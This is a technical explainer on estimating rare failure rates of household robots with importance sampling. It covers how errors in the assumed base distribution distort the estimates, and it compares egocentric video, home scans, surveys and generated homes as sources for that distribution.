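The calculation so far assumes a standard deviation of 2 cm. Suppose people are a little more careless than the tester believes, and the real standard deviation is 2.5 cm, or 1.25 in the units of the example. The real failure rate is then about 6.9 in 10,000, about 22 times the estimate.

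The tester cannot detect this error from the 450 runs. Each run starts from an offset drawn from the proposal, and whether the policy succeeds at that offset does not depend on what people do at real sinks. The assumed spread is used only afterwards, to compute the weights. If the real spread is different, the same runs still fail, the standard error is still 10%, and the effective sample size does not change. The tester would report a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.8 in 100,000 when the real failure rate is 69 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo would do no better, because it would draw its offsets from the same assumed spread.

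Small errors in the spread also matter, because the failures lie so far out in the tail:

| Real standard deviation | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Ratio to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cm | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 cm | 3.2 | 1 |
| 2.1 cm | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 cm | 69 | 22 |

A change of one millimetre more than doubles the rate. A 10% standard error from sampling matters little when the other error could be this large.

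If the tester recorded the offset and outcome of each run, anyone with a better estimate of the spread can reuse the same 450 runs by recomputing the weights. For a spread of 2.5 cm, this gives the new rate to within about 8%. Only measurements of real mugs can settle which spread is right. A hundred measured positions would usually be enough to tell 2.5 cm from 2 cm, but not to show whether the distribution stays normal as far out as 8 cm, because the careful household leaves its mug that far out only about once in 30,000 times.

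Researchers who develop these methods generally state the assumption openly. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, assume that the base distribution is known, and point out that all failures are then inside the modelled domain by definition. If the model covers only a mug's offset, a mug with a spoon sticking out of it has no weight and can never appear in the estimate. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, describe a method for robots whose uncertainties follow "arbitrary, but known" distributions. That requirement is reasonable for sensor noise, which an engineer can measure on a bench, but nobody can measure the habits of households that way.

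### Long episodes and crowded rooms

The mug example has one random number per episode. If a person is moving about while the robot works, there is a new random event at every moment, and the weight of the episode becomes a product over its time steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here s_t is the state of the room and the robot at step t, x_t is the disturbance at that step (a hand reaching out, an error in the robot's sensors), and d is the disturbance's probability under the base distribution. The probabilities of everything else, including the physics and the robot's movements, appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The tester can therefore treat the simulator and the policy as black boxes.

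The spread of a product of ratios grows very fast with the number of ratios, even when each one is close to 1. Suppose that each disturbance is a standard normal variable and that the proposal shifts each by half a standard deviation. The average squared weight over T steps is then e^(T/4). Over 20 steps that is about 150, so the effective sample size is about 1/150 of the number of runs. Over 200 steps it is about 5 × 10²¹, and in a test of any feasible size one or two runs would carry almost all the weight, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy.

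The same thing happens with many dimensions in a single scene. Placing thirty loose objects in a kitchen takes 180 numbers, and shifting each by half a standard deviation gives an average squared weight of about 3 × 10¹⁹. If the tester shifts only the number that matters, the position of the pan handle, the other 179 ratios equal 1 and don't affect the weight. In a kitchen, however, the tester seldom knows in advance which number matters.

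Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state that the variance grows roughly exponentially with dimension. To address this, they let the proposal depend on the state, as Corso and colleagues did before them. A neural network takes the current state as input and outputs the distribution for the next disturbance, so it can push hard at the steps where a push matters and leave the disturbances at other steps nearly unchanged. In the pendulum example, it learns to push toward the side where the pendulum is already leaning. The network also has to model only one step's disturbance at a time, whereas a single proposal for the whole episode would have to describe all the steps together.

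Corso and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy idea to reinforcement learning and update the network from weighted failures, but the weights are unstable in long episodes. Delecki and colleagues avoid these weights in training. They keep a set of episodes, replace each one with a new episode at a probability that depends on how likely the new episode is and how closely it resembles a failure, and fit the network to the set. They also replace the hard line between failure and success with a smooth curve, so that near misses can guide the search before it finds any real failures.

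They compared the methods on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten estimates each. The true failure rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. The table gives the average size of the error as a share of the true rate.

| System | Random numbers per episode | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
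| Pedestrian crossing | 500 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The comparison can't reliably measure errors much smaller than the smallest ones reported, because the "true" rates are themselves estimates from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which leaves an uncertainty of 7%. The older method's results are less surprising than they look, because Corso and colleagues had already reported that their algorithms failed in early trials with high-dimensional disturbances. Even the better method has been demonstrated only on models with at most 13 state variables, far fewer than a furnished room has.

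The pedestrian crossing is the closest of the four to a household. The learned proposal steers a simulated pedestrian into the road and slows them down so they stay in front of the car longer. A kitchen version would steer a cook's hand into the path of the robot's arm. It would then need d, the probability that a real cook reaches that way at that moment, given the arm's position. For now, d would have to come from an expert's judgement.

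### From cars to a walking robot and a banana

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) bring the method from driving to robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. Their corresponding author, Shuo Feng, also led the driving studies of 2021 and 2023. They mainly want to train better policies. A small neural network learns from the robot's own successes and failures to score how risky a situation is, and they use its scores to collect training data in risky situations. They train a specialist policy on that data and keep the original one. At run time, a gate chooses between the two policies by comparing the risk score with a threshold. They test the result on five sets of tasks, counting failures on three of them and using the risk scores again on the other two to build the proposal for an importance-sampling test.

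One of these is a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that has to cross uneven ground. At each step the simulator places a bump or hollow in its way, chosen from a grid of 10,000 combinations of distance, sideways position, radius and height. The robot fails if it falls, hits the ground with its body or thighs, gets stuck, or runs out of time. The original policy failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes, so ordinary testing would produce about one failure per 2,800 episodes. The researchers sampled bumps and hollows in proportion to their risk scores, with a 1% uniform share mixed in, and multiplied the step weights along each episode. To limit the degeneracy that long products cause, they returned to uniform sampling when a check on the running product triggered the switch.

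With about 120,000 weighted episodes for each version, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy to 1.47 in 10,000 for the new system. With uniform bumps, the original policy would have failed in about 43 of that many episodes. In the weighted test it failed in at least 681, the number of episodes in which it failed and the new system succeeded. In another 335 episodes, the new system failed and the original succeeded.

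Six rounds of training brought the failure rate down to 2.43 in 10,000. The rest of the fall came from lowering the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, which let the same specialist take over more often. The researchers chose the new threshold by testing several on separate episodes. A policy trained on randomly collected data never got below 3.38 in 10,000, even with a gate, but its training settings and number of rounds were also different.

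The other weighted test used a real robot arm, an AgileX Piper, which had to put a banana on a plate. The risk network had only 321 parameters. It took the positions of the banana and the plate from the first camera image and was trained on 99 labelled episodes. The researchers generated 10,000 candidate scenes at random, drew 50 of them, oversampling the risky ones, and ran each policy on those 50.

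| Policy | Weighted failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.15% | 6.22–16.72% |
| Further trained on random scenes | 18.05% | 9.43–28.25% |
| Further trained on random scenes, with gate | 8.53% | 4.59–13.12% |
| Specialist alone | 6.05% | 1.83–11.93% |
| Specialist with gate | 3.72% | 1.31–6.63% |

The 50 weights have an effective sample size of 12.44, and He and colleagues call the estimates imprecise. The interval for the original policy is nevertheless about as narrow as 140 ordinary trials would give. As with the mug, this is possible because the effective sample size describes all the runs, while the error in the failure rate depends on the runs that failed. The intervals may still be too narrow, because the researchers obtained them by repeatedly resampling the 50 trials, and resampling cannot include a heavily weighted failure that did not occur in them. The interval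 for the gap between the gated specialist and the gated alternative runs from 0 to 9.9 percentage points, so the evidence that targeted training did better here is weak.

The same risk network chooses the training scenes, controls the gate and influences which scenes are tested. If it underestimates the risk of some scenes, the specialist will get little training on them, the gate may not switch to the specialist when they occur, and the proposal will rarely sample them. The uniform share of the proposal is the only protection, and in 50 trials it amounts to a handful of scenes.

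In both tests the base distribution is uniform over the candidates. A ten-centimetre bump in front of the robot dog counts as much as level ground, and each of the 10,000 banana scenes counts as much as any other. He and colleagues note that such a pool need not equal the full physical deployment distribution, and that their results are not a safety certification for places with people in them. The estimated failure rate of 3.72% applies to a table where the banana is equally likely to lie in any of the generated positions. A household that keeps its bananas in a bowl would need different weights. It could calculate them if it had the scenes and outcomes of the 50 trials, but after this second reweighting only a few trials might carry much weight.

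## Building a distribution from recorded homes

Zhao and colleagues built a base distribution for lane changes by recording real ones, reducing each to three numbers and fitting curves. A tester could try the same with household objects such as mugs and pans. Existing recordings of homes include video from head-mounted cameras, scans of furnished rooms, and surveys of where people keep things. But most of their makers wanted material for training or testing robots, and chose what to record and discard for that purpose.

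### From a recording to a probability

The tester first chooses the variables likely to affect the chore, because no existing dataset is large enough to estimate a distribution over all 180 position numbers for a kitchen with thirty loose objects. For wiping the hob, these variables might be which pans stand on it, how far each handle sticks out past the edge, and whether anyone is within reach. Leaving out a variable means assuming that it makes no difference to the robot.

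*Learning Object Arrangements in 3D Scenes using Human Context* (Jiang, Lim and Saxena, 2012) was an early attempt to fit probability curves to household objects. It describes each object's place relative to a person using it, with separate curves for distance, angle and height, so a television ends up facing the sofa. The model stays small because it does not need a separate curve for every pair of objects. Across 20 rooms and 47 objects, the predicted places were on average 1.6 metres from the correct ones, whereas a few centimetres matter for a pan handle. Labellers chose the correct places, so the curves describe where people think things should go.

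The tester then has to locate the objects in the recordings. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LIVIN*, ran four object detectors on detailed 3D copies of 30 lived-in homes. The detector with the best overall score found 42% of the visible objects, and 28% of its detections matched no object. Training the detectors on these homes, which Xu and colleagues had not done, would probably help. Missed objects distort the frequencies if a detector finds an object more easily in some positions than in others. Suppose it detects a pan 80% of the time when the handle sticks out and 40% of the time otherwise. If 5% of pans have their handles sticking out, about 9.5% of the pans it detects will.

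With a list of placements, the tester can estimate frequencies by room and surface. A simple model of a scene is

$$p(x) \approx p(r)\prod_i p(s_i \mid o_i, r)\;p(u_i \mid s_i, o_i)$$

where r is the type of room, o_i is an object in it, s_i is the surface the object stands on, and u_i is its position on that surface. Each factor is a count divided by a total, such as the share of kitchen mugs that stand beside the sink.

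Multiplying the frequencies of individual object placements assumes that the placements are independent, which is rarely true in real homes. Suppose each of ten kitchen items is out on the worktop one evening in ten. If they were independent, all ten would be out together once in 10 billion evenings. But if the household washes up nine evenings out of ten and leaves everything out on the tenth, all ten are out together one evening in ten. The single-item frequencies are the same in both cases, so the tester also has to record which items were out together.

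The total must also describe rooms at the start of a task, as p(x) does. Suppose a pan handle sticks out over the edge for one hour a day, while someone cooks. A photographer who visits at random times will see this on about 4% of visits. If half of the requests to wipe the hob come during that hour, the robot will see it in half of those tasks.

Some surfaces will have a count of zero, and the tester has to decide what probability to give them. The usual fix, smoothing, adds a small number to every count. Suppose a mug was on one of five surfaces in each of 500 recorded placements and never on a sixth, the floor. Adding 0.5 to each of the six counts puts a mug on the floor about once in 1,000 placements, and adding 1 puts it there about twice. If the robot always steps on a mug on the floor, adding 1 instead of 0.5 roughly doubles that part of its estimated failure rate, though the records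 include no mug on the floor to support either figure.

Testers often smooth measured positions along a surface by replacing each point with a small bell curve and adding the curves up, a method called kernel density estimation. This widens the distribution. In the earlier mug example, the offsets had a standard deviation of 2 cm and the robot failed beyond 8 cm. With 100 measured offsets, a textbook rule gives each small curve a standard deviation of about 0.84 cm, so the smoothed distribution has a standard deviation of about 2.17 cm on average. The estimated failure rate rises from 3.2 to about 11 in 100,000.

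### Head-mounted video

Robot researchers now collect a great deal of egocentric video, filmed with cameras that people wear on their heads. Large collections of everyday life began with Ego4D in 2022. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset with Ego4D and several others, and is the source of the figures below for Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and the two Egocentric collections. The table also includes *EgoLive* (2026), a dataset from the Chinese retailer JD, and the video that Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) used to train their models in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*.

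| Collection | Hours | People recording | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | Daily life in nine countries |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | Cooking and other activity in their own kitchens |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Not stated | Factory work |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Not stated | Manual labour |
| *EgoLive* | 1,680 | Recruited operators | Home services, shops and other work |
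| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | 83% workplaces, 17% households |
| Dong and colleagues | 30,000 | 14,019 | 116 kinds of place, none above 8.3% of the data |

The largest collection has about 27 times as many hours as Ego4D, but most of the added hours show paid work. For a kitchen robot, the 100 hours of EPIC-KITCHENS-100 may be more useful than the 100,405 hours of Egocentric-100K. HubEgo-100K contains about 1,760 hours from households. Another 27% of its hours show trades practised in homes, such as sewing at a home table or a tradesperson working in a client's house. Those hours show real rooms, but they are poor evidence of how a family normally uses those rooms.

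The video in HubEgo-100K is also heavily edited. Contributors film a named task, and software keeps only the stretches in which their hands are performing it. The software also removes any sustained view of another person's face and any frame in which it detects a child. Amirian and colleagues also removed tasks in which someone cares for another person. These choices are reasonable for training and privacy, but they remove the situations whose frequency matters most to a tester, such as a toddler walking in while a pan is on the hob. Amirian and colleagues then evened out the hours across 56 types of task, and warn that the resulting shares do not show how often people do each task.

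The recordings also cover the day unevenly. Only 17% of the HubEgo-100K hours come from the evening, when many households cook, and half of the contributors recorded less than 22 minutes each. The *EgoLive* videos typically last one to three minutes, and each shows a single activity.

A video that opens as someone starts to wipe the hob records the scene at the right moment, unlike a photograph taken at a random hour. But the person wearing the camera is doing the chore, so the video contains no example of what a household robot would face, which is doing the chore while that person does something else nearby. There is also no footage from the hours when nobody wears the camera, and the inside of a cupboard appears only if the wearer opens it.

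Dong and colleagues used their 30,000 hours to train world models rather than to study frequencies. World models are neural networks that predict the next frames of a video from a starting image and the person's movements. They measured how well the predicted outlines of the hands and of the handled objects matched the real ones, on a scale where about 0.9 is the practical maximum. As the training data grew, the score for hands approached 0.8, while the score for objects levelled off near 0.57 for their mid-sized model. They suggest this is partly because friction and weight are hard or impossible to see, and the hand hides the point of contact.

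This limits how well a world model trained on such video could generate household situations in roughly their natural proportions. The generated hands would move plausibly, but the pans might not respond as real pans do, and more video of the same kind would not bring the pans' score close to the hands'. A tester who needs only starting positions can take them directly from the frames, but the proportions would still be those of the collection. If homes are one of the 116 kinds of place, they make up at most 8.3% of the data, far less than the share of their time that most people spend at home.

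### Thirty homes, scanned once

A scan covers a whole room, including the corners nobody is using. For LIVIN, Xu and colleagues started from a floor plan of each home, a 3D scan with true dimensions, and photographs taken from known camera positions. An AI agent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) listed every object it could find in the photographs, then built the walls and fittings and placed the objects inside. It wrote code for cupboards and other things with moving parts. For the rest, an image model produced a clean picture of each object, and a generator turned the picture into a 3D shape. After every stage, people corrected the results by comparing them with the photographs.

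The finished set contains 319 rooms and 12,808 objects, about 40 per room, and 1,559 of the objects have moving parts. The rooms are much more crowded than those in most computer-generated homes. The set also records which objects stand together, which the independent model above gets wrong. But the software fills in whatever the cameras missed. The image model generates the hidden side of a kettle, and the agent builds drawers that slide open, though photographs cannot show what was in a closed one. The agent also had to keep objects from overlapping, which may have separated some that were leaning on each other or piled up.

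Each scan captures a home on one occasion, so it cannot show whether the pan on the hob is there every day or how the kitchen looks while someone is cooking. Xu and colleagues do not say where the homes are, how they chose them, or whether the residents tidied first. The test tasks include a steriliser cabinet under a kitchen counter, which is common in China and rare in Europe. The homes average more than ten rooms, counting bathrooms and balconies, so they are probably not small flats.

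Even if the 30 homes were a random sample, they would give only rough estimates. If 3 of the 30 kitchens had a handle over the edge, the share in all kitchens could be anywhere from 2% to 27%, at 95% confidence. If none did, the share could still be as high as 9.5%. An arrangement found in one home in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of being in the set. The 12,808 objects add little precision, because objects in the same home reflect the same residents' habits.

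Thirty homes can show a tester which arrangements occur, and they are good places to test a robot. They can also reveal gross errors in an assumed distribution. For example, LIVIN is enough to refute a model that puts five objects in a typical kitchen.

### Asking people where things go

Surveys cost less than recordings and can cover objects that rarely appear on camera. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked 372 online workers about 268 categories of object. Each worker saw an object and a simulated room and sorted the room's surfaces into three groups: where the object would be before tidying, where it would be afterwards, and where it was unlikely ever to be. The answers about untidy rooms are useful because most datasets show tidy homes.

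These judgments are still opinions about a room that nobody lives in. Ten workers judged each pairing of object and room, so the smallest possible share above zero is 10%, but a tester of rare failures needs to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. To measure agreement, Kant and colleagues kept the eight most consistent of the ten answers. Even so, agreement was mostly only fair to moderate on Fleiss' kappa, a standard scale where zero means no better than chance. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

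Removing the two least consistent answers makes sense for a tidying robot that needs one reasonable place for each object, but a tester needs those answers because they may come from people who keep painkillers in the cutlery drawer. The survey also records which surface an object would be on, but not its position on that surface.

For *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025), volunteers photographed their kitchens and marked the drawer or cupboard that held a particular item, such as the bottle opener or the painkillers. The dataset has 100 pairs of an item and a photograph, from 74 kitchens. Unlike a scan, it records what is inside closed cupboards, though only for one or two items per kitchen.

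People guessed the right place from the photographs about 30% of the time. That is well above chance, since the average photograph showed about 19 drawers and cupboards. But a distribution built from people's guesses would still often put the item in the wrong drawer or cupboard.

Levi Richter and colleagues explain that the real set is so small because photographs of homes contain personal details that are hard to remove, and because collecting many of them from volunteers is slow. Participants left out anything sensitive, and the researchers checked every image for identifying details. For the 6,500 development examples, they used public pictures of kitchens, and hired annotators could only guess what was behind the doors.

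### Placements that nobody has recorded

However many homes a tester records, some future placements will be of kinds that are missing from the record. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate how many while breaking codes during the Second World War. If a record contains N placements, and N₁ of them are of kinds that occur only once, then

$$P(\text{next placement is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

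To see why, we can remove each of the N recorded placements in turn and check whether its kind appears among the others. The kind will be missing N₁ times, once for each kind recorded only once. The next real placement is in nearly the same situation, except that it is compared with N placements instead of N − 1, so N₁/N is a good estimate of the chance that its kind is new.

If 400 of 10,000 recorded placements are of kinds that appear only once, about 4% of future placements will be of unseen kinds. The pan example had a total failure rate of 8 in 10,000. A policy that failed in only 2% of the unseen placements would add another 8 in 10,000, doubling the rate, and the tester would have no recorded examples of those placements. The tester can estimate the total probability of the missing kinds this way, but cannot tell what they are or how the robot would handle them.

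The answer depends on what counts as a kind. Software wrote a short description of each of the 72,754 episodes in HubEgo-100K, and 80.5% of the episodes have a description that no other episode shares. If each distinct description is a kind, then by the formula about four in five new episodes would be of an unseen kind. This matches the figures in Amirian and colleagues' paper, where about 81% of the episodes towards the end of the dataset, taken in random order, bring a new description. Many of these are probably familiar chores in different words. If each noun is a kind instead, the last tenth of the video adds only 84 kinds to a total of 3,709.

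A tester can therefore make the unseen share look small by using broad kinds. "Pan on the hob" will soon appear thousands of times, but it includes both pans whose handles stick out and pans whose handles do not. Kinds need to be narrow enough that the robot's chance of failure is about the same throughout each one, and collecting examples of narrow kinds takes a long time. Amirian and colleagues found that the number of different nouns grew roughly as the hours of video raised to the power 0.29. If kinds of placement grew the same way, cutting the unseen share from 4% to 1 in 10,000 would take about 46 million placements.

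The formula also assumes that the next placement comes from the same source as the recorded ones. A new home is a different source, since each household repeats its own odd habits. If one family always keeps its scissors in the fridge, a year of recording will show this hundreds of times, so it will not count as rare. To allow for this, the tester can count the placements whose kind appears in only one home, however often it appears there. If these make up 12% of the record, about 12% of the placements in a new home will be of kinds not in the record.

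Dong and colleagues' video shows how badly the estimate can fail when the people making the recordings also change. Their training set has 1.15 million clips from 116 kinds of place. Even if every kind occurred only once, the formula would give an unseen share of only 1 in 10,000. Their test video came from a separate recording campaign with different sites, equipment and people, and about a quarter of its clips showed kinds of place absent from the training set. The two campaigns may have labelled similar places differently, which would explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 2,500.

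### Correcting for who agreed to be recorded

Survey researchers adjust for an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it, using the same arithmetic as an importance weight. If flats are 20% of the recorded homes but 45% of all homes according to the census, each recorded flat gets a weight of 45/20, or 2.25. Each recorded house gets a weight of about 0.69, because houses are 80% of the recorded homes and 55% of all homes.

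Suppose the recordings show a handle over the edge 4% of the time in houses and 10% of the time in flats. Reweighting to correct the share of flats raises the overall average from 5.2% to 6.7%. It also reduces the effective sample size from 300 homes to about 216, because the few recorded flats now carry much of the weight.

Census housing data usually cover the type of dwelling, the number of rooms, whether the residents own or rent, and how many people live there, but not how people cook or whether they clear up afterwards. Reweighting therefore assumes that, within each group, people who let a camera in have the same habits as those who refused. Suppose that 80% of people in flats would refuse, and that those who refuse leave handles out 20% of the time, compared with 10% for those who agree. The true figure for all homes would be 10.3%, but census weighting would give at most 6.7% because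 the census does not record this habit.

Adding characteristics helps only as long as there are enough homes to fill the groups. Four types of dwelling, four household sizes and three regions make 48 groups, so 30 homes would leave at least 18 groups empty, with nothing to reweight. Statisticians can instead match the totals for each characteristic separately, a method called raking, but this assumes that the combinations are predictable. If the record has no large families in small flats, raking gives their weight to small families in flats and large families in houses.

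Most of the video collections lack the information for even this step. Amirian and colleagues removed locations from HubEgo-100K and published no information on age or sex, to protect their contributors, so a tester cannot tell which country a kitchen is in. Scans and storage surveys cover few enough homes that researchers could ask each household a few census questions at little cost.

The census may also be the wrong target. It describes all homes, but the failure rate depends on the homes that have the robot. The first buyers will probably be richer than average, with larger kitchens, and some may buy a robot because they find it hard to keep their homes tidy. The manufacturer could use buyers' addresses to compare their homes with the recorded ones, but only after it has sold the robots.

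## Using computer-generated homes as the distribution

LIVIN's thirty scanned homes are too few to estimate how often anything unusual occurs, and recording more takes time and consent. Software can build as many homes as a tester wants. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedural generator, a program that builds each house by making random choices under fixed rules. It produced 10,000 furnished virtual houses in an hour on one workstation. Every random choice has a probability, so the program defines a distribution over homes that a tester can use as the base distribution. This distribution doesn't have the gaps that recordings leave, but the programmers chose its probabilities.

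### How ProcTHOR draws a house

1. Pick one of 16 room specifications, such as a house with a bedroom connected to a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room.
2. Cut an outline to shape, divide it into the required rooms, and decide which rooms connect.
3. Choose the lighting and the doors.
4. Place the floor-standing furniture one piece or one group at a time. There are 18 kinds of group, such as a dining table with four chairs. Labels on each type of object guide the placement, so that a sofa may stand in a living room but not in a bathroom, and a fridge goes against a wall.
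5. Add windows and paintings to the walls.
6. Put small objects on the furniture, such as cups on the kitchen counter.

The program also varies colours and materials, and takes objects from a library of 1,633 models. Deitke and colleagues put the number of possible floor layouts at over 100 billion. They wanted this variety because they built the houses to train robots in simulation.

Each rule also sets a frequency. If a rule puts a cup on the counter in 60% of kitchens (an invented figure), a robot in those houses will find one there in 60% of kitchens, however common that is in real homes. Li, Ju and colleagues (2026) write in *HomeWorld* that hand-designed assumptions bias the layouts and object distributions of rule-based datasets. This may do little harm in training, since a robot can benefit from practising an arrangement more often than it will meet it. But a tester who computes a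 failure rate from the same houses is using the programmers' guesses as p(x).

Some arrangements never occur. ProcTHOR keeps enough floor clear for a robot to get through every room of its 10,000 houses without touching anything, so a hallway blocked by a laundry basket has a probability of zero. *RoomCraft* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem: when a procedural generator has to satisfy many constraints at once, objects collide and the program has to remove some furniture. This probably happens most in crowded rooms, the rooms testers would most like to see.

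### Homes from language and image models

Newer generators use models trained on text and pictures to determine what a room looks like. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sorts scene generators into those that use procedural rules, learned layouts or planning by AI agents, though many systems combine these.

*Holodeck* (2024) starts from a text description. A language model lists the objects and writes constraints on where they go, and a solver finds positions that satisfy them. SceneSmith and SAGE add checks. According to *Beyond Placement and Articulation* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), SceneSmith divides the work among AI agents acting as designer, critic and coordinator, while SAGE builds the room for a given task in a loop that includes visual and physical checks.

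*SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) uses generated images to lay out rooms. A model that handles both text and images, using real and designed rooms as examples, divides the room into zones, such as a sleeping area and a desk area. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image, then draws the furniture in each zone. Other software estimates the 3D position of each piece, moves pieces that overlap, and restores relations visible in the image, such as a chair facing its table. Starting from different noise produces a different arrangement of the same furniture.

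These generators still determine how often a chair stands beside a desk, even though nobody has to write that frequency down. An image model learns from the pictures people make, and people probably photograph their rooms more often when the rooms are tidy. The five relations that SceneBloom can restore all describe furniture in its proper place, so its repairs may make the rooms tidier still. In SAGE, the amount of clutter depends on when the loop stops adding objects. When Liu and colleagues asked each system for the same five types of room, SAGE produced an average of 34 objects per room and Holodeck produced 18. Someone who chose between the two for other reasons would unintentionally nearly double or halve the clutter in the base distribution.

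Li and colleagues come closer to measured frequencies, at least for floor plans. They trained a language model on about 300,000 real plans from an online property site. These plans record how real rooms connect, but they cover only advertised homes whose plans the software could read reliably. An image model still generates the furniture.

### Weighting the inputs instead of the room

An importance weight requires the probability of the situation under the base distribution, which is usually impossible to compute for a finished generated room. The program may have placed the lamp before or after the chair, and may have tried and rejected other positions. All these histories can produce the same room, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these histories. *Infinigen Indoors* (2024), another rule-based generator, improves its floor plans step by step and places objects with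 a constraint solver, so each room results from a long search. For SceneBloom, the sum would run over every noise pattern that produces the same furniture in the same places.

The remedy is to weight the random numbers that go into the program. Let u stand for all of those numbers, r(u) for their probability density, and g(u) for the room that the program builds from them. The failure rate over the generator's rooms is

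$$P_g(F) = \int r(u)\,P(F \mid g(u))\,du \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r(u_i)}{q(u_i)}\,f_i$$

where the tester draws the inputs u_i from a proposal q and f_i records the outcome of run i, as before. The program draws its inputs from standard distributions, so r(u) is known. Whatever it does with them afterwards, including collisions and repairs, is part of g and needs no probability.

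Suppose a kitchen generator draws a number between 0 and 1 and leaves a pan handle over the edge whenever the number is below 0.05. A tester who wants the handle over the edge in half the tests can draw numbers below 0.05 half the time. Runs with the handle over the edge then get a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the others get 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The kitchen's other random choices don't affect the weight if the tester doesn't change how they are made, even if a language model makes some of them and answers differently each time.

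Importance sampling works less well when no single input controls the position of the pan handle. In a diffusion model, thousands of noise numbers shape the picture together, so the weights degenerate as they do in long episodes. Shifting 10,000 of these numbers by a twentieth of a standard deviation each would give an average squared weight of about 70 billion. The tester can easily change the request from "a kitchen" to "a kitchen with a pan handle over the edge", but would then need to know how often real kitchens match the second request, and that frequency is what the tester was missing.

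For generators like these, a tester can instead build a large pool of rooms by running the generator normally and choose the tests from it, as He and colleagues did with their 10,000 banana scenes. Each room in a pool of 10,000 has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. If the tester suspects a room is dangerous and picks it with probability 1 in 500, its weight is 0.05. The method needs no access to the program's inputs, but it can only test rooms that are in the pool, and an arrangement that the generator produces once in 100,000 rooms will probably be missing from a pool of 10,000. The generator's speed limits how large the pool can be. At the speeds Liu and colleagues report for a single graphics processor, 10,000 rooms would take SceneBloom about 19 days and SAGE about 17 months.

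### How far generated rooms are from real ones

The estimate from weighted inputs is unbiased for the generator's homes, so its usefulness depends on how closely those homes resemble real ones. A simple check is to count objects. Xu and colleagues compared LIVIN with five other sets of indoor scenes. The last column below divides each set's objects per room by its objects per square metre.

| Dataset | Origin | Objects per room | Objects per m² | Implied room size |
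|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-FRONT | Designers | 6.93 | 0.39 | 18 m² |
| ProcTHOR | Rules | 18.33 | 0.82 | 22 m² |
| HSSD | Designers | 20.17 | 1.58 | 13 m² |
| MetaScenes | Scans of real rooms | 21.76 | 1.63 | 13 m² |
| ReplicaCAD | Copy of real spaces | 30.48 | 0.38 | 80 m² |
| LIVIN | Scans of lived-in homes | 40.15 | 3.70 | 11 m² |

LIVIN has 4.5 times as many objects per square metre as ProcTHOR but only 2.2 times as many per room, because its rooms are about half the size. The datasets in the last two rows both copy real places, but their densities differ almost tenfold. ReplicaCAD's figure of 80 square metres per room is the size of a flat, so it probably reflects how its makers divided up the space.

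The totals also depend on what counts as an object. ProcTHOR's object categories include doorways and windows, while Xu and colleagues built LIVIN's windows as part of the walls. If the ProcTHOR count includes doorways and windows, the gap in loose objects is wider than the table shows. A tray of cutlery might be one object in one dataset and thirty in another. The figures are good evidence that generated rooms are emptier than these thirty homes, but the factor of 4.5 is too rough to use as a correction.

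Liu and colleagues compared arrangements as well as counts. They reduced each room to a list of numbers: which kinds of furniture it contains, how many of each, and how the pieces lie around a central one, such as the bed in a bedroom. They then measured the distance between generated and real rooms with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity score for two rooms x and y,

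$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical rooms and falls towards 0 as they differ. The constant σ, the typical distance between two real rooms, sets how quickly it falls. With G for the generated rooms and R for the real ones, the squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(G,G)} + \overline{k(R,R)} - 2\,\overline{k(G,R)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different rooms. If both sets come from the same distribution, a generated room is as similar to a real one as two real ones are to each other, and the three terms cancel apart from sampling noise, which can push the estimate slightly below zero. The value can't exceed 2.

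The researchers used two collections of scanned real rooms, Matterport3D and Scan2CAD, as references. SceneWeaver, in the table, is another generator that an AI agent runs.

| Rooms | Distance to Matterport3D | Distance to Scan2CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 0.251 | 0.234 |
| SAGE | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| SceneWeaver | 0.201 | 0.180 |
| SceneBloom | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| Real rooms held out of the reference | −0.001 | 0.014 |

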